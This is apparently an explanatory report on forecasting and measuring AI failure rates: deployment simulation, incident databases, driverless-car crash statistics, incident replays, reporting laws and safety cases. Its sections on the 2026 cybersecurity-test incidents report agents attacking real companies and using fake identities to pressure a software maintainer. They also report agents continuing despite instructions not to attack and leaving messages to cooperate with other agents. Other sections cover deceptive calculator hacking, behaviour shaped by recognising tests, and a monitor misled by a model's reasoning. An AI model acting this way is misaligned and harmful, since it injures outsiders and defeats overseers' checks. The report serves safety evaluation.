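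Simulation was more useful when behavior changed. It gave a better forecast than the previous rate for eight of the 11 kinds of behavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Always predicting no change works well when rates are stable, but it never warns of a problem. Simulation's advantage on large changes is therefore useful, although the evidence is only 11 cases from one release.

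The evidence that simulation estimates rates better than adversarial prompts do is also modest. Simulation's estimates were closer for six of nine kinds of content (*p* = 0.047). The *p*-value was 0.006 before the researchers corrected an error in the competing forecasts. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory.

Simulation probably did better on direction than on size because the researchers measured direction by comparing simulations of the new and old models, which canceled out any constant bias in the method. They measured size by comparing a simulation with reality, so the bias remained.

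### The miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

A forecast like this can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Let *F* be the forecast from the old conversations, *S* the simulated rate on the new ones, and *R* the real rate. Then:

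*F*/*R* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*R*)

The first factor is the effect of changed traffic, since both runs use the same model and simulated environment. The second is the effect of the environment, since the traffic comes from the same deployment. The two can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

With a perfect environment, the largest error for any kind of misbehavior would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this difference. Their explanation is plausible because calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, but they have not yet published forecasts from the corrected system.

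This split requires traffic from the new model, so it comes too late for a release decision. Before release, a developer could run the old model on its own conversations and compare the result with its real record. A large gap would reveal a problem with the environment. To use that gap to correct the forecast for the new model, the developer would have to assume that both models respond to the flaw in the same way, which is doubtful if only one has learned to misuse the browser.

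The environment matters even more for agents, whose actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm being forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex. They gave this second model the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

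Without these aids, a language model asked to pick the real record out of a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. This is encouraging for the developer of the hypothetical coding agent, who needs imitation tools for five-hour jobs. But the original record helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one, and a long job gives the new model many chances to do so.

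### Conversations from other people and other years

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. They generated new replies to 100,000 of these conversations for each of three models. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of cases, they correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

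An outside evaluator usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. For misbehavior such as deception, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1. With so few categories, the difference could be due to chance.

Conversations two years old were informative even though what people ask changes over time. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured this change within WildChat using a similarity score on which 1 means two sets of prompts are alike and 0 means they have almost nothing in common. English prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, while English prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored 0.05. This suggests that launching a product in a new region could change its traffic far more than a few months'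 delay would.

They also trained small language models on prompts from one group of users and tested them on prompts from another group. On average, these models lost 88% of comparisons with rivals trained on the second group. A loss means only that an automated judge preferred the rival's answer, so this figure is not a failure rate. The rivals also had an unusual advantage, because they may have trained on other prompts from the same people whose prompts were in the test. A large general-purpose model would probably be less affected by the change in users.

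Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehavior varied from week to week within one model's deployment. For the typical misbehavior, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of it. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, which should reduce the error from changed traffic but leaves fewer examples of rare or seasonal requests.

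### Tests that look like tests

Developers struggle to set one covariate, evaluation awareness, to its deployment value. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. It often gave simple reasons, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to write the answer to a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people doing homework or trying out the model's abilities.

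If a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test, the reweighting formula shows that such tests provide little information about real use. About 94.6% of real use does not look like a test, but the same is true of at most 1.1% of the test transcripts, so each of those transcripts would need a weight of at least 86. A set of 1,000 tests would contain at most 11 such transcripts, and its effective sample size would be at most about 12. The weight is undefined in the groups where GPT-5.2 classified every transcript as a test.

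That calculation assumes that the classification matches what the model believed while it worked. But the researchers asked for the classification afterward, in a separate session, so it shows only that the clues were there. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, depending on the kind of test, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of cases in real use. These rates could be too low, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

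Neither measure shows how recognizing a test affects the failure rate. If a model recognizes every test but behaves the same way as it would otherwise, its test results still apply. Williams and colleagues used automated monitors to rate how much awareness of being tested had influenced the model's decisions, and the ratings were higher in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. A more direct check would keep the task fixed and change only the clues that it is a test.

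Simulation removes most of the clues that a conversation is a test, because the messages come from real users. The study used three measures of awareness, including one for reasoning about how the model is overseen. On all three, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use, so at most about 14% of simulated conversations could have looked like tests.

In that comparison, however, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that contain the old model's replies. The new model might detect that those replies are not in its own style, which the comparison could not have shown.

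### New abilities and rare failures

Unlike a collection of difficult prompts, simulation gives a developer a realistic mix of ordinary requests and a known exposure. But it can only cover requests that people made to the old model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to "any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model can do.

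If customers used an older version of the coding agent only for short offline tasks, a simulation based on their requests would not estimate the failure probability on five-hour live jobs. Customers might start sending such jobs because the new version is better. The four GPT-5 models do not test this case well, since all four served the same chat product within eight months.

A simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The researchers suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and correcting for the resulting bias, much as importance sampling does for answers.

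The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has a similar limit. It found none in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, so the team concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of them. That conclusion assumes the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for its sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behavior first appeared. But that is only one behavior, it was fairly common, and the team already knew about it.

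The graders can be wrong too, and checking the forecast against real use might not reveal their errors. If a grader misses half of all lies in both the simulation and the real conversations, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

### From a correct answer to a good outcome

Simulation also stops at the model's reply, although harm often depends on what the user does next. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) estimates how much this matters by reanalyzing a randomized trial in which people used language models to identify a medical condition. The models identified the condition 95% of the time when given complete descriptions written by doctors. People who used them in conversation were right only 34% of the time, no better than people without a language model.

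Raman and colleagues divided the gap by changing one condition at a time:

| Conditions | Correct | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write a complete description in one message | 95% | |
| Patients write one message | 83% | 12 |
| Patients have a conversation with the model | 64% | 19 |
| Users make the final decision | 34% | 30 |

They attribute the first two drops, 31 points in total, to "task assumptions", which a developer can check by comparing test conversations with real ones. The last 30 points come from "outcome assumptions", and checking those requires information about what people decided or what happened to them. A better benchmark could therefore close only about half the gap.

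Raman and colleagues acknowledge that such decompositions depend on the order of the steps, and a different order could make the split much less even. The last step, which accounted for users' decisions, cut the success rate from 64% to 34%, a relative drop of about 47%. If that step came first and cut the original 95% by the same proportion, the rate would fall to about 50%. Outcome assumptions would then account for 45 points and task assumptions for only 16. The 30 points attributed to the last step are also whatever remained after the other steps, so they may include differences that nobody measured.

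Either way, a simulation that started from real patients' conversations could capture the first two drops but not the third, so at best it would forecast a failure rate of 36%, when the actual rate was 66%. Asking users for their opinion may not reveal the missed failures. In another study that Raman and colleagues describe, health workers preferred notes written with a language model's help, but the help did not improve their decisions about which patients to test for diseases such as malaria.

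## Incident reports and operating records of deployed AI

Once people are using a system, its failures leave traces in complaints, news articles and company logs. Outsiders mostly see the failures that someone decided to report. The number of reports to expect depends on three quantities:

expected reports = exposure × failure probability × chance that a failure is reported

Suppose customers give the coding agent a million short offline tasks and ten thousand five-hour live jobs. It wipes a directory on one in 100,000 of the short tasks and one in 1,000 of the long jobs, and customers report half of these failures.

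| | Short offline tasks | Five-hour live jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure probability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a failure is reported | 50% | 50% |
| Expected reports | 5 | 5 |

If short and long tasks each produce five incident reports, but the long tasks fail 100 times as often, someone who has only those ten reports cannot see the difference in failure rates. The Challenger engineers similarly could not see the effect of cold in a list of only the flights with damage.

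A developer who knows the exposure can recover the factor of 100 without knowing the chance of a report, as long as that chance is the same for both kinds of task. The actual failure rates are harder to estimate. If customers report half of all wipes, five reports from 10,000 long jobs give a 95% interval of about 0.03% to 0.23% for the failure rate. If the developer knows only that customers report between 5% and 100% of wipes, the best estimate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 1%.

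A second source of reports can narrow that range. Suppose the developer's monitor catches eight wipes on long jobs, and customers reported four of those eight. Customers then seem to report about half of all wipes, so their five reports imply about ten wipes in total. This calculation assumes customers and the monitor detect failures independently. If both tend to catch the obvious ones, the true total is higher.

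The chance that a failure is reported also varies between conditions. A customer watching a five-minute task will probably notice a missing directory. After a five-hour job on a shared system, a colleague might find the loss days later and never connect it to the agent. If customers reported only 5% of wipes on long jobs, short tasks would produce ten times as many reports as long jobs, even though long jobs were 100 times as dangerous.

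### Incident databases

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. Most submissions are news articles, and editors group those about the same event into a single incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead scans the world's news automatically and uses AI models to select and classify events.

Both therefore depend heavily on what journalists cover. Suppose users notice half of a chatbot's serious errors, journalists hear about one in 20 of those, and they write about one in ten of the errors they hear about. Only one error in 400 would then reach the news. A single well-documented case proves that a kind of failure happens, but the number of reported cases is weak evidence of how often it happens.

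*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how hard it is to add exposure, in this case miles driven, to incident records afterward. The study divided driverless-car incidents from the AI Incident Database by the miles companies reported driving in California from December 2020 to November 2024. It found 1.67 incidents per million miles over 23.4 million miles, which implies about 39 incidents.

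That rate is not directly comparable to the human rate of roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, though the numbers look close. The incidents came from several jurisdictions, but the miles came only from California. If half of the incidents happened outside California, the state's rate would be half as high. The database also includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police.

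The study found no clear trend either. It estimated that the incident rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, which over four years adds up to about two-thirds of the average rate. But with so few incidents, the data were also compatible with no change (*p* = 0.27).

### Driverless cars, where the miles are known

Driverless cars are better documented than most AI systems. US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. But a fair comparison with human drivers has to account for differences in reporting.

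Self-driving car companies report many minor bumps that a human driver would not. IIHS reviewed 736 crashes on public roads and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a police report. These serious crashes included 89 involving Waymo vehicles, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies' mileage was not available, so nobody can tell from these counts whether Cruise's cars were safer than Waymo's.

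Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation, a rate of 1.3 per million miles, compared with about 4 for human drivers. If those 64 were only 22% of Waymo's driverless crashes, the full rate would be about 5.8 per million miles, which is 45% higher than the human rate instead of 68% lower.

Human drivers, by contrast, don't report every crash that they should. If police hear about only two-thirds of a certain kind of crash, the true human rate is 1.5 times the recorded one, and a driverless fleet that matched the recorded rate would be a third safer than human drivers. An error in this correction could therefore create the appearance of a substantial safety benefit or hide a real one.

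*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving, corrected for under-reporting, road type and vehicle type. Waymo had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. Another comparison, based on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Claims should be less sensitive to differences in reporting, because people who suffer a loss have a financial reason to file whether or not the other car had a driver. Waymo's advantage was nearly as large against recent car models with driver-assistance features.

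Serious injuries seldom go unreported, but they are rare. For the 220 million miles through March 2026, Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a 94% reduction. That implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. If the benchmark of 50 is right, three crashes give a 95% interval of 82% to 99% for the reduction. EVwire reports a difference of 45 instead of 47, which hardly changes the result.

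Some studies have only crash data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, using both a narrow and a broad definition of a police-reportable crash. A mix can mislead in the same way as a list of incidents. If total crashes fall by 80% but rear-end crashes fall by only 60%, the rear-end share doubles even though there are fewer rear-end crashes.

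The study also uses quasi-induced exposure, a method from traffic research that estimates exposure from the crashes themselves. Researchers usually assume that drivers who were not at fault in a crash are a representative sample of the traffic. If driverless cars were 10% of the blameless vehicles but only 4% of those at fault, they would cause crashes at about 0.4 times the human rate. The method has no obvious equivalent for AI agents, because a failed coding job does not usually involve a second, blameless agent.

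### New cities and missing weather

Waymo's overall crash rate mostly reflects driving in three places. By March 2026, Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area accounted for 90% of its driverless miles. Atlanta, where Waymo began operating more recently, accounted for 2.4%. Even if cars in Atlanta crashed three times as often as cars elsewhere, the overall rate would rise by only about 5%.

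The separate record for Atlanta is encouraging but short. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same miles, and Waymo had none. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have a 30% chance of having no such crashes over that distance. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate of these crashes is 2.5 times the human rate. Two other reductions that Waymo reported in Atlanta were statistically significant.

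Waymo leaves a city out of its crash charts until its cars have driven enough miles there for a statistical comparison. This avoids showing very noisy estimates, but it makes the charts least informative about the cities where Waymo began driving most recently.

Driving conditions also vary within a city. Waymo (2023) listed road type, traffic, pedestrian density, weather and time of day among the factors that a fair comparison between driverless systems should consider. Its mileage table breaks miles down only by city, so it doesn't give the mileage needed to calculate failure rates in heavy rain or on freeways. None of the five cities gets much snow, so their combined 220 million miles are weak evidence about failure rates in a northern winter.

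### Incidents in cybersecurity tests

In 2026, several AI agents took harmful action against real people and companies while attempting cybersecurity exercises. Their testers did not intend this, and nobody had a failure rate for it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against outsiders in ten runs. One was among 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

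Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The effective number of runs was therefore smaller than 43.

The 21% also applies to unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve within its intended scope.

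In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in its own tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs, and in four of these a model attacked the same company.

The right denominator for those seven runs is unclear. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. After learning that this search had missed some relevant runs, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further incidents as serious as the four it knew about. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower. Most of the added transcripts probably had nothing to do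 with hacking exercises, so they lowered the calculated rate without adding much evidence about the dangerous conditions.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But with only four incidents to test it on, the 95% interval for the share of such incidents it would detect runs from 40% to 100%.

Incidents like these can also reveal conditions that testing missed. Anthropic says its earlier tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its scope. Either condition alone might have been harmless.

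### Replaying an incident

A case report describes something that happened once. To estimate how likely it was, researchers can cut the transcript just before the harmful decision, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it makes the same decision. They can then change one piece of information, repeat the test, and compare the two rates to see whether that information affected the decision.

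Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet it could reach was simulated. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The table gives the share of reruns in which each model took the action in question.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Reruns with the action |
|---|---|---|
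| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the internet is real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The important covariate for Opus 4.7 was permission. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate by two-thirds, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading data. When Mythos 5 saw signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. Even after the plain statement, it looked for a simulated way to carry out its plan in 22% of reruns.

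Timing also affected whether Mythos 5 stopped. It did so 90% of the time when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A test that places every safety instruction just before the decision could therefore greatly overstate how often the model would obey in a long job.

Replays can also show that a good outcome was lucky. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model recognized that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each set of ten actions had the same independent chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and a model that had settled on continuing might never stop.

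In October, AISI (2026) described its own replays in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the software maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples (12%, 95% interval 3% to 31%).

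A developer who tested the model only by asking it questions would have missed this failure, because the model's answers changed as the evidence accumulated while its behavior stayed the same.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay starts from a situation that has already arisen. The failure probability in ordinary use also depends on how often the model gets into that situation:

P(failure) = P(reaching the decision) × P(harmful action | reaching it)

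Mythos 5's 45% is an estimate of the second factor. If one job in 10,000 led to such a decision, about one job in 22,000 would fail. If only one in a million did, about one in 2.2 million would fail. The replay results would be the same in both cases. Anthropic says it does not know how often the necessary conditions occur in deployment.

The starting point is also unrepresentative because researchers choose it after something has gone wrong. By then, the model may have spent hours on a bad plan, and part of the measured rate may come from its tendency to continue a plan it has already begun. When researchers put a newer model into the same transcript, that model has to continue a plan it might never have started.

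Both organizations therefore also built simulated exercises that models attempted from scratch. The results for the four models that appear in both studies differ greatly:

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

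Mythos 5 did worst in both studies, but it was 200 times as likely as Mythos 5.1 to fail in AISI's exercises and only 2.5 times as likely in Anthropic's. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, and the AI system running its simulations tried to provoke bad behavior. A developer could not apply the failure rate from either study to another set of tasks, and even reusing the ratio between two models would be risky.

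Evaluation awareness complicates both sets of results. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's newer models had improved or had become better at recognizing tests of their alignment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it also stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. It might act more carefully if it believed the results were real, so the test may overstate the danger. Even so, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) shows a practical benefit of studying incidents, because AISI was able to test the model for this behavior before its public release.

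### Failures that monitors miss

Incident transcripts can also help a developer estimate the last factor in the reporting identity, the chance that someone notices a failure. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcripts to see what it would have caught. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

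The monitor would have caught the research model's incident, but probably only because that model eventually wrote that it had caused harm. Such a monitor would make a model that admits its mistakes look more dangerous than one that explains them away. If two models' chances of detection differ in this way, ranking them by number of flagged incidents can give the wrong order even when their exposure is identical.

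AISI discovered its own incident because an agent sent data through a network that hides where traffic comes from, which set off a general security alarm. AISI was not monitoring the exercise itself, so a similar incident that set off no alarm might not have been counted.

### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The report covers the date, what happened, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar requirement with a 72-hour deadline.

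The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

None of these laws requires an incident report to state how many times people had used the system. A regulator who received five reports about each of two models would be in the same position as IIHS was with Cruise and Zoox. The EU Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data for as long as the systems are in use. Those data could include exposure, but the Act does not specifically require it.

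The thresholds also exclude many warnings. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. An incident in which a model deceives its developer can qualify without injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The 2026 cybersecurity incidents would probably not have qualified, because they injured nobody and the deception was aimed at outsiders.

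Developers could make such reports much more useful by adding a monthly count of agent sessions, broken down by task length and tool access. This would reveal little about any individual customer. It would let a regulator see that five reports from 10,000 sessions on long tasks are more worrying than five from a million sessions on short ones.

### Near misses and the normalization of deviance

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from safety engineering between hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and losses, which are the harm itself. Hazards are more common, so they can reveal a problem earlier. Before Challenger, no shuttle had been lost to O-ring failure, but engineers had recorded damaged O-rings for years.

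People can also draw the wrong lesson from such a log. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger launch decision and described a process she called the normalization of deviance, in which an organization breaks one of its own safety norms, nothing terrible happens, and the violation gradually becomes normal. At NASA, O-ring erosion was at first a sign that the joint was not working as designed. After several shuttles returned safely with eroded O-rings, managers came to treat erosion as an acceptable risk.

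In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are vulnerable to this process. They point to commercial pressure, weak outside oversight and safety concerns that never reach decision-makers. They also warn that each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model, even if that model is much more capable.

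In its account of its incident, AISI explains that giving agents internet access had been common practice and that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same reckless behavior in reports on earlier models.

The absence of disaster is some evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat it as such. A shuttle with a 1% chance of disaster per flight is about twice as likely to complete 24 flights safely as one with a 4% chance. The 24 safe flights before Challenger should therefore have made the lower figure somewhat more credible, but they were weak evidence about damaged O-rings. Seven flights returned safely with field-joint damage, which gives a 95% upper bound of 35% on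 the chance of disaster when such damage occurs.

A near miss also provides information about two probabilities. Suppose the developer expects the coding agent to try to wipe a directory on one job in 1,000, and the backup system to fail one time in ten. The estimated chance of permanent loss is then one in 10,000 per job. In the first 100 jobs, the agent tries to wipe a directory five times, and the backup works every time.

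The backup now looks more reliable. If the developer's original estimate carried as much weight as ten trials with one failure, the new estimate is one failure in 15. But the agent now appears to wipe directories on 5% of jobs, so the chance of permanent loss is:

5% × 1/15 ≈ 0.33%, or about one in 300

That is 33 times the original estimate, even though nothing was lost. A manager who thinks only about the backup will feel reassured, but an engineer who considers how often the agent needs it will be alarmed. The manager's reaction would make sense if everyone had already known that the agent tried to wipe directories on 5% of jobs, because the five successful recoveries would then have lowered the estimated risk from 0.5% to 0.33%.

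Past success is even weaker evidence when conditions change. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military aircraft. Important details differed on the 737 MAX, and the subsystem contributed to fatal crashes.

Research on normalization also lacks a denominator. Barkett and colleagues examine Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes, all of which investigators documented in detail. They acknowledge that these cases show how organizations drift toward failure, but not how often such drift ends in disaster. Organizations that relaxed their rules and never had an accident seldom receive the same scrutiny, and some may have had good reasons for relaxing them.

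Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell learning from normalization before a disaster. Researchers could collect every revision of AI companies' safety policies and compare the revision dates with the dates of other events. If the changes mostly follow new safety evidence, the companies are probably learning. If the rules mostly loosen after a competitor releases a new model, normalization is the more likely explanation.

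## Reporting the uncertainty in a safety case

Before the Challenger accident, NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. The physicist Richard Feynman reported this range in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on the accident. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

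The flight record could not settle the disagreement. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would be safe 79% of the time, so the engineers' estimate fitted the record almost as well as the managers' did.

Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as widely, and Feynman added his own. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total, with perhaps 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half of that time. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, which gives a failure probability of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The estimate is rough, but a reader can see and dispute both the running time and the guess. Management gave no comparable calculation for its estimate of 1 in 100,000.

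NASA officials also used an engineering term to make a warning sound reassuring. On the January 1985 flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through its radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that a safety factor is spare strength in a part that is working as designed, and the O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. Similarly, a new bridge has no safety factor if its expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through.

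The officials also had a fitted curve for predicting erosion, but some measurements were twice what it predicted. Because of that scatter alone, erosion predicted to reach one-third of the radius could reach two-thirds.

NASA eventually used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the shuttle's risk from the first launch onward. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes the analysis, and collectSPACE reports the results. The table compares them with earlier estimates, including two from the 1980s that Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett collected in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

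| Source | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982, from engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983, with more use of past data | 1 in 35 |
| NASA in hindsight, for the 16 flights ending with Challenger | 1 in 10 |

The hindsight figure is also an estimate, and it may be too high. NASA put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 after that. At those risks, the chance of all 24 flights before Challenger returning safely was only about 7%. Still, the engineers were probably too optimistic as well, and the early estimate that relied more on data came closest.

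In 1988, the National Research Council found that NASA still accepted risks on the basis of written, qualitative justifications. NASA kept a list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and required a justification for flying with each one. The Council thought these justifications were slanted toward proving the design safe and sometimes left out significant evidence against it. NASA also gave all the most critical parts the same formal status, regardless of how likely each was to fail.

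The Council recommended probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the chances of the events that lead to it. It also told NASA to hire more people with statistical training, but warned against putting numerical analysis above sound technical judgment.

### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts that safety cases usually have. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is a test result or other established fact. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

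For the hypothetical coding agent, the claim might be that it leaves the code broken on at most 8% of customers' short offline tasks. This claim sets a limit on the failure probability, while the evidence, a record of 1,000 tests, provides an estimate of it. The argument has to connect the two with reasons why the test record applies to customers, who send a different mix of tasks.

Some AI safety cases don't explain why their evidence supports their claims. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. For untested conditions, that argument is the most important step, because the evidence comes from different conditions.

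An example in Lee and colleagues' template for AI safety cases shows how easily a safety case can omit uncertainty. An organization sets a risk threshold of 0.25, estimates its system's risk score at 0.18, and accepts the system because the score is below the threshold. The example gives no interval. If the score were a failure rate from 18 failures in 100 tests, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 27%, which includes the threshold. With 180 failures in 1,000 tests, the interval would be about 16% to 21%, entirely below the threshold, and the conclusion would be much better supported.

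Other parts of the template do call for confidence intervals. But the paper's case study has a similar weakness. In it, GPT-4o replaced one of two people scoring bids for government contracts. The human-AI pairs were inconsistent on 2.8% of 200 synthetic bids, compared with 3.0% for pairs of humans. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse, but the difference amounts to less than half of one bid.

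They also report 95% confidence that the rate is below their 5% limit. If each bid counts as either consistent or inconsistent, a rate of 3% means six bids, and the interval is about 1% to 6%. They could have obtained their stronger result if they scored disagreement by degree. In either case, the interval would apply only to synthetic bids, not to the real ones the system would later judge.

Srivastava proposes a stricter rule. The evaluator fixes the maximum tolerable failure rate before testing, so a developer can't pick a threshold after seeing the score. The evidence supports the claim only if the upper confidence bound is at or below that rate. Otherwise the claim is "unresolved", which does not mean the system is safe. Under this rule, 18 failures in 100 tests would leave unresolved the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.25.

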